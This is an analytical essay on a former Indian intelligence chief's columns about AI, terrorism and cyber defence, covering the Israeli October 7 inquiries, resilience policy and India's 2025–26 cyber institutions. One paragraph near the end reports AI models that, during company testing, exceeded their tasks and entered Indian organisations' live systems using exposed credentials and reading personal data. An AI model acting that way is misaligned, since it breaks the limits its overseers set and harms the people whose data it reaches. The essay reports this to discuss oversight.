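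Recent attacks look more traditional. After the explosion near Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025, investigators focused on a group of educated suspects, including doctors. CSIS's *Understanding the Red Fort Attack in New Delhi* reports that a former hospital paramedic, Maulvi Irfan Ahmad, allegedly recruited and radicalised all of them. Social media seems to have helped draw them in, but the alleged recruiter was someone they could meet in person.

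Terrorism has also become less deadly as AI has spread. *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11* (Hasnain, 2026) cites the Global Terrorism Index, which counted 5,582 deaths in 2025, 28 per cent fewer than the year before and the lowest figure since 2007. I don't think this total is good evidence about AI's effect, since most of the deaths occur in a few war zones where guns and territory matter far more than software. Hasnain, a retired general, warns that terrorists have dispersed and adapted.

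Narayanan said much the same in 2014, when he called it a "grievous error" to take two quieter years in India as proof of success. His warning proved right abroad within months, when Islamic State, one of the groups he had listed, overran large parts of Iraq and Syria. But mass-casualty attacks in India's big cities became rarer over the following decade.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) expects AI to make propaganda, recruitment and planning easier without transforming terrorism overnight. He also expects it to give governments better tools for catching terrorists, with a risk of excessive surveillance. Narayanan raised a version of that risk in 2019, when he warned that people could program AI to sort others by race, ethnicity or religion.

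In the 2014 lecture he also said that data mining and text analysis had never predicted the exact place and time of an attack, and could at best indicate its type. He therefore wanted the agency to investigate attacks thoroughly and avoid speculative analysis.

### The Hamas attack and the Israeli inquiries

That scepticism helps explain why the theory about Israel appealed to him. Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking some 250 hostages, and his column appeared twelve days later. He wrote that "some experts" blamed Israel's intelligence failure on its overuse of AI, and that Hamas had apparently concealed its intentions by distorting the information that reached Israel's AI systems. He named none of the experts and qualified the claim with "possibly" and "appears", but a blogger's *Exponential Explosion of Digital Uncertainty* repeated the first part without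 qualification, stating that AI had caused the failure.

Israel had Hamas's plan more than a year before the attack, whereas if he was right, the machines should have lacked the crucial information or received a false version of it. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas document of about 40 pages, which it code-named "Jericho Wall". The document described a rocket barrage, drones to knock out the cameras and automated guns along the border, and gunmen crossing in large numbers by paraglider, on motorcycles and on foot. Hamas followed the plan closely. Israeli officers who read it had decided that such an attack was beyond Hamas's abilities.

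In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, warned that a Hamas training exercise matched the plan. A colonel overruled her, dismissing the scenario as imaginary.

The Israeli military published its own findings in February 2025. It admitted that it had failed to protect civilians, largely because it had believed for years that Hamas was deterred and preferred quiet and economic benefits to a large war. Commanders treated Gaza as a lesser threat than Iran and Hezbollah, prepared for much smaller raids and trusted the border barrier. The night before the attack, they noticed that Hamas members had activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards, but found innocent explanations for the signs.

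The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, followed with its own findings in March. It had received versions of the plan in 2018 and 2022 but never turned them into a scenario Israel should prepare for. It concluded that it could have prevented the massacre had it acted differently. It also pointed to the difficulty of running agents in Gaza and to a government policy of buying calm, which let Hamas build up its forces. Both organisations were judging themselves, and the Shin Bet had an interest in spreading the blame to politicians. But their accounts agree with the earlier reporting on the main point, that Israel had the warning and did not believe it.

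Narayanan was right that Hamas practised deception. It stayed out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and another armed group, Islamic Jihad, and seemed eager for more Gazans to get permits to work in Israel. This misled people because they took it as confirmation of what they already thought. Hamas did not need to poison an AI system's data, and the inquiries' published findings do not describe any such poisoning.

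Technology did contribute in other ways. The barrier's cameras, sensors and remote-controlled guns allowed the army to keep fewer soldiers on the border, and Hamas disabled much of the system in the first minutes. Unit 8200 had stopped listening to Hamas fighters' hand-held radios because it considered this a waste of effort. Some officers later told The Washington Post that the unit's enthusiasm for engineering and AI had pushed aside older skills, such as knowledge of Arabic and the habit of arguing with superiors. Their account is the best evidence for Narayanan's view, though it concerns what the unit valued and whom it promoted more than any error by a machine.

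So the failure lay mainly in the assumptions, and the machines made those assumptions easier to act on. Narayanan mentions that people sometimes called the conflict the "Yom Kippur War 2023", and the comparison supports this view. In October 1973, when AI played no part, Israeli intelligence also had good warnings, including from a source close to Egypt's president, but discounted them because it was convinced that Egypt would not attack until it had better aircraft and missiles.

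Israel was unusually well informed by the standard of his 2014 lecture. It knew the type of attack and roughly where it would come, and lacked only the date. Better software might have found a few more clues to the date, but the same commanders would have received them.

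## Whether states are prepared

In his February 2022 column, Narayanan argues that Western states spent a decade preparing for one enormous cyberattack, a "cyber Pearl Harbour", and treated cyber security as a military matter, while criminals gained ground through many smaller attacks. Israel's army made the opposite mistake when it prepared for small raids and suffered a huge one.

Schneider (2022), in *A World Without Trust*, recalls that Leon Panetta, as US defence secretary, warned of a "cyber–Pearl Harbor" and Janet Napolitano, as homeland security secretary, of a "cyber 9/11". Neither happened. Gordon and Rosenbach (2022), in *America's Cyber-Reckoning*, suggest that traditional deterrence would stop America's adversaries from attempting such an attack even if they wanted to.

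Anne Neuberger, who handled cyber security in Joe Biden's White House, wrote in Foreign Affairs (*China Is Winning the Cyberwar*) that most of America's critical infrastructure was "unready for battle". She saw Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that penetrated American telecoms companies, as a sign of that weakness. The Foreign Affairs podcast also relayed her warning that advances in AI have made a paralysing attack in a crisis more likely than ever. If she is right, the United States was badly prepared for large attacks as well as small ones, and Narayanan's diagnosis fits officials' statements better than the defences they built.

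### The remedies and where they came from

Narayanan wants states to protect data first, give the police a larger role, spread networks out, keep backups and decide what should stay offline. He also wants to stop companies from leaving others to deal with the damage that weak security does to the country.

Much of this comes from Jacquelyn Schneider, a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, whose essay appeared online on 14 December 2021, about two months before Narayanan's column. His quoted passages on networks, backups, offline systems and trust match hers almost word for word, including the call for "decentralized and dense networks, hybrid cloud structures, redundant applications". He used quotation marks but didn't name her. Gordon and Rosenbach's essay, in the same issue of Foreign Affairs, opens with much the same diagnosis as his, though by then the idea was common enough that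 he could have found it elsewhere.

Schneider bases her case on network theory. A network with many small nodes and several routes between them can still work when some nodes and routes fail, because traffic takes another route. A centralised network fails much sooner because a few nodes carry everything. She therefore wants spare applications, staff who have practised working through a failure, and physical copies of the most important data, such as votes. For a few systems, such as nuclear command and control, she thinks older analogue equipment may be safer, though less efficient. India's electronic voting machines follow a similar principle, with no network connection and a printed paper slip for each vote.

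Resilience of this kind has drawbacks, as she admits. Extra nodes also give intruders more places to attack, a complaint Narayanan made about connected devices in 2019. Spare machines help little if they all run the same faulty software, as the CrowdStrike outage showed.

Backups also give only limited protection against ransomware. P. K. Mallick, a retired Indian major general, told Business Standard in *Cyber war without a strategy* (2026) that ransomware loses its power against an organisation with proper backups. This is true of gangs that only lock files, provided they can't reach the backups. But many gangs now also steal the files and threaten to publish them, which backups can't prevent.

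This is a good reason to protect data first, by encrypting the most sensitive records and limiting who can open them. But protecting data can conflict with keeping a service running. Vivek Yadav, a retired naval commander who works on cyber security at the defence ministry, told Business Standard that India designs government systems to "fail-secure", putting the integrity of data ahead of uninterrupted operation. This makes sense for military secrets but much less for a hospital. Narayanan offers no rule for deciding which should come first.

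Narayanan began his career as a police officer, so it is unsurprising that he sees a larger role for the police, an idea absent from Schneider's essay. Police can trace ransom payments, seize servers and arrest suspects, which makes crime less profitable. In June 2021, for example, American investigators recovered about $2.3 million of the ransom that Colonial Pipeline had paid. Arrests are harder, because many gangs live in countries that won't hand them over.

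Narayanan's point about companies is a standard one in economics. A pipeline operator decides how much to spend on security based on its own likely losses, but a shutdown also hurts drivers, airlines and everybody else who needs fuel, so the operator tends to spend too little. Biden's National Cybersecurity Strategy made this argument and proposed regulation as the answer. An article in Lawfare objects that the government had not done the legal and economic analysis it would normally do before an action such as blocking a merger. Narayanan leaves open the hard part of the problem, which is choosing between regulation, legal liability and compulsory insurance.

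### Offence, deterrence and international rules

According to Mali, Narayanan said at the Kolkata seminar in 2019 that India needed "both defensive and offensive capabilities". This is hard to reconcile with his later complaint that the West had militarised the problem. The two positions would be compatible if governments used offensive tools only against hostile states and left criminals to the police. But Narayanan called for offensive capabilities while discussing targeted attacks on Indian businesses and the spread of connected devices, where many of the attackers are criminals.

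Schneider, whose proposals Narayanan adopted, doubts that offensive operations can stop a steady flow of small attacks. An analysis from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, goes further, concluding that cyber attacks neither provoke nor deter other cyber attacks and rarely force an enemy to do anything. Pre-emptive operations would therefore risk escalation without making anyone safer.

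Nye (2022) argues in *The End of Cyber-Anarchy?* that deterrence works in cyberspace, but differently from nuclear deterrence. As Wladawsky-Berger (2022) summarises the argument, a nuclear state must prevent a single event, while cyber attacks happen constantly and the aim is to keep them within limits, as with ordinary crime. Arrests, laws and social pressure all help. Nye's argument supports Narayanan's proposal for the police much better than his call for offensive weapons.

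Mallick told Business Standard that an attacker must enter an enemy's systems long before a conflict and stay there unnoticed, collecting intelligence. Once the order comes, he said, "what was espionage becomes destruction". The other side can't easily tell whether an intruder intends to spy or destroy, so preparing for a war may look like starting one. An agency that wants such access also has a reason to keep software flaws secret instead of having them fixed. America's National Security Agency did this with the flaw behind EternalBlue, and WannaCry was the result. Narayanan's warning about reused code therefore supports restraint in offensive operations.

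India seems to have used some offensive cyber capability during Operation Sindoor in May 2025. Yadav said that India disrupted servers that attackers were using to control attempts to breach its networks, an offensive action with a defensive purpose. He gave no details, and Devanny and Laudrain note that there is little evidence about India's current cyber operations.

Narayanan also calls for international coordination but doesn't say what states should agree on. Henry Kissinger, whom Wladawsky-Berger quotes, doubted in 2019 that arms control could work in cyberspace, because it depends on inspections and shared information. Nye was more hopeful about informal rules, which he expected to develop over decades. He thought a complete ban on cyber weapons was unlikely but a taboo on attacking hospitals was plausible.

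### Privacy and the intelligence agencies

Narayanan told the Synergia audience in 2019 that nobody could claim unlimited privacy in a connected world. According to the Synergia Foundation, he wanted to balance individual privacy with the needs of the state, using "cast iron procedures" to maintain that balance. He thought people should discuss the limits, set them and then obey them.

Narayanan didn't say who would check that the agencies obeyed, and in India this is the main difficulty. The Intelligence Bureau has no founding statute, and no parliamentary committee supervises its operations. The data protection law of 2023 lets the central government exempt its own agencies. It is a pity that he hasn't said which controls work inside such an organisation, because as a former director of the Bureau he would know better than almost anyone.

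The Pegasus affair shows how spyware can be misused without strong controls. From 2019, reports emerged that somebody had used Pegasus, an Israeli spyware program, against Indian journalists, activists, opposition politicians and officials. The government neither confirmed nor denied buying it. In 2021 the Supreme Court set up an inquiry, which reported the next year that India needed stronger safeguards. According to Devanny and Laudrain, the government did not cooperate with the inquiry, and the inquiry did not publicly blame the government. India has also stayed out of the two main international efforts to agree on responsible use of spyware, one led by the United States and the other by Britain and France.

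### India's defences in 2025 and 2026

India has many more cyber institutions than when Narayanan left office. Takshashila Institution's *Three Things India Should Do in the Age of Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, a brief from May 2026, describes the three main ones. CERT-In dealt with more than 2.9 million incidents in 2025. The National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre covers sectors such as power, banking and health. The National Security Council Secretariat has a National Cyber Security Coordinator, who can't give orders to the other agencies.

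India still had no strategy to tie them together in February 2026. The Secretariat had drafted one by 2021, but the government had not adopted it. Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, told Business Standard that nobody had settled whether civilians or the military should be in charge of cyberspace. The armed forces have a joint doctrine for cyber operations, but it doesn't resolve who does what outside the military. Patil gave the example of digital payments, which are clearly critical infrastructure. He saw no coordination between the central bank and the military's cyber agencies to protect them. He also thought the police and the armed forces both had far too few trained people.

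Patil also credited the security agencies, saying that India had faced nearly 1.5 million attacks in three weeks during Operation Sindoor and had never suffered a cyber incident that disrupted critical infrastructure. The attack count probably includes many automated attempts that had no chance of succeeding. The claim about infrastructure is too generous, because in November 2022, nine months after Narayanan's column, ransomware disabled the servers of the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in Delhi, one of the country's leading public hospitals. The hospital kept treating patients because staff could work on paper, which they did for about two weeks. This is good evidence for Schneider's advice.

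The government moved faster on AI. On 26 April 2026, less than three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, CERT-In issued an advisory on frontier AI. CERT-In told organisations to treat every newly disclosed critical flaw in widely used software as one that attackers could exploit "within hours, not weeks". The advice is sound, but hard to follow for a hospital or small power company that takes weeks to test an update before installing it.

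In May, CERT-In followed up with a blueprint for reducing exposure, and in June it issued guidelines that require technology makers to use AI-assisted security testing. Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, listed these steps in parliament in July, according to *India fortifies cyber defences against AI-driven threats, says MoS Jitin Prasada* (2026). He added that CERT-In was using AI to detect malicious websites and had held ten exercises on AI-driven threats in June and July, with 1,470 participants from 345 organisations, or about four from each. His list does not show whether organisations now repair flaws any faster.

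Officials also show interest in the threat that worried Narayanan most in 2023. Prokerala's *Defence experts discuss evolving threats, including AI, cyber landscape* (2026) reported that the head of the Defence Cyber Agency and the National Cyber Security Coordinator both attended a military seminar on "Cyber-Enabled Cognitive Warfare" in November 2026, so the military and civilian sides were at least both represented.

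### Dependence on AI companies

In the October 2023 column that the Dukakis Institute republished, Narayanan wrote that AGI "perhaps" called for closer collaboration between states and the technology sector, but admitted that this was "easier said than done". He thought reining in or even halting the most advanced work might not be easy, but feared the consequences of leaving it alone. He proposed no tests, licences or reporting duties for AI developers.

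Anthropic gave about 50 companies access to Mythos so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers did. A Takshashila Institution brief describes the group as entirely American. In late May India was still negotiating for access with Anthropic and the American government. The brief suggests that India has leverage because more than 2,100 multinational corporate centres, many of them belonging to companies in the group, operate there and depend on Indian power and telecoms. It also proposes a small task force under the Coordinator and continuous monitoring of critical networks in place of occasional audits. These proposals are much more specific than anything in Narayanan's columns.

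The government's longer-term answer is to build its own technology. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, said in July that India had "no other option", according to The Pioneer's *Build AI, cybersecurity to tackle rising threats* (2026). Narayanan's fear of digital colonialism is another argument for doing so. Domestic models could reduce India's dependence on foreign suppliers, but for now they would probably find fewer flaws than the best American ones.

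In October CERT-In disclosed that it had also relied on AI companies to report intrusions by their own models. The companies said that during research and testing, the models had gone beyond what their tasks allowed and reached the live systems of Indian organisations. The models used passwords and connection settings that people had left exposed, and read business records that included personal data. Ravindran and Joshi point out that none of the affected organisations seemed to notice. Since 2022 CERT-In has required organisations to report incidents within six hours of noticing them, but that rule doesn't help when an intrusion goes unnoticed. CERT-In did detect a separate criminal campaign that used AI tools.

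Ravindran and Joshi want independent checks on AI systems and mandatory reporting, so that India doesn't have to rely on the companies' good faith. The government was still working on an AI safety and governance framework in September, according to Free Press Journal's *India Needs Strong AI Defence Capabilities Amid Rising Risks*. The collaboration Narayanan wanted had therefore begun, but largely on terms the companies set.

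### Narayanan's authority and interests

Narayanan's experience is most relevant to how governments handle warnings. He has seen agencies fail to act on intelligence, and he knows how hard it is to make ministries work together. He writes about the behavior of AI systems and computer networks as an informed reader of other people's work, as in the 2022 column.

Oddly, Narayanan says least about organisation, the part he knows best. He doesn't explain in his columns which agency should lead, how much money it needs or who should supervise it. He does have opinions on such matters, and at the 2019 Synergia panel he criticised the National Security Adviser's role. Each column is short, but he has written several, so lack of space doesn't fully explain the omission.

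His views on AI and cyber security seem to have attracted little or no published criticism. Most of what others have written about the columns summarises them for examination candidates, who need to remember his arguments more than test them. Neuberger, the Cato Institute and Nye disagree with positions he shares, but none of them was replying to him.

His chairmanship of CyQureX gave him a financial or professional reason to stress the danger, because frightened companies buy more protection. The company also sold data protection, the first item on his 2022 list. But backups, paper records and better policing would have added little to its sales. He was also warning about terrorists' use of digital networks in 2014, just after he left public office. He had left the company by October 2023, yet his warnings that month and in August 2024 are at least as dire as the earlier ones.
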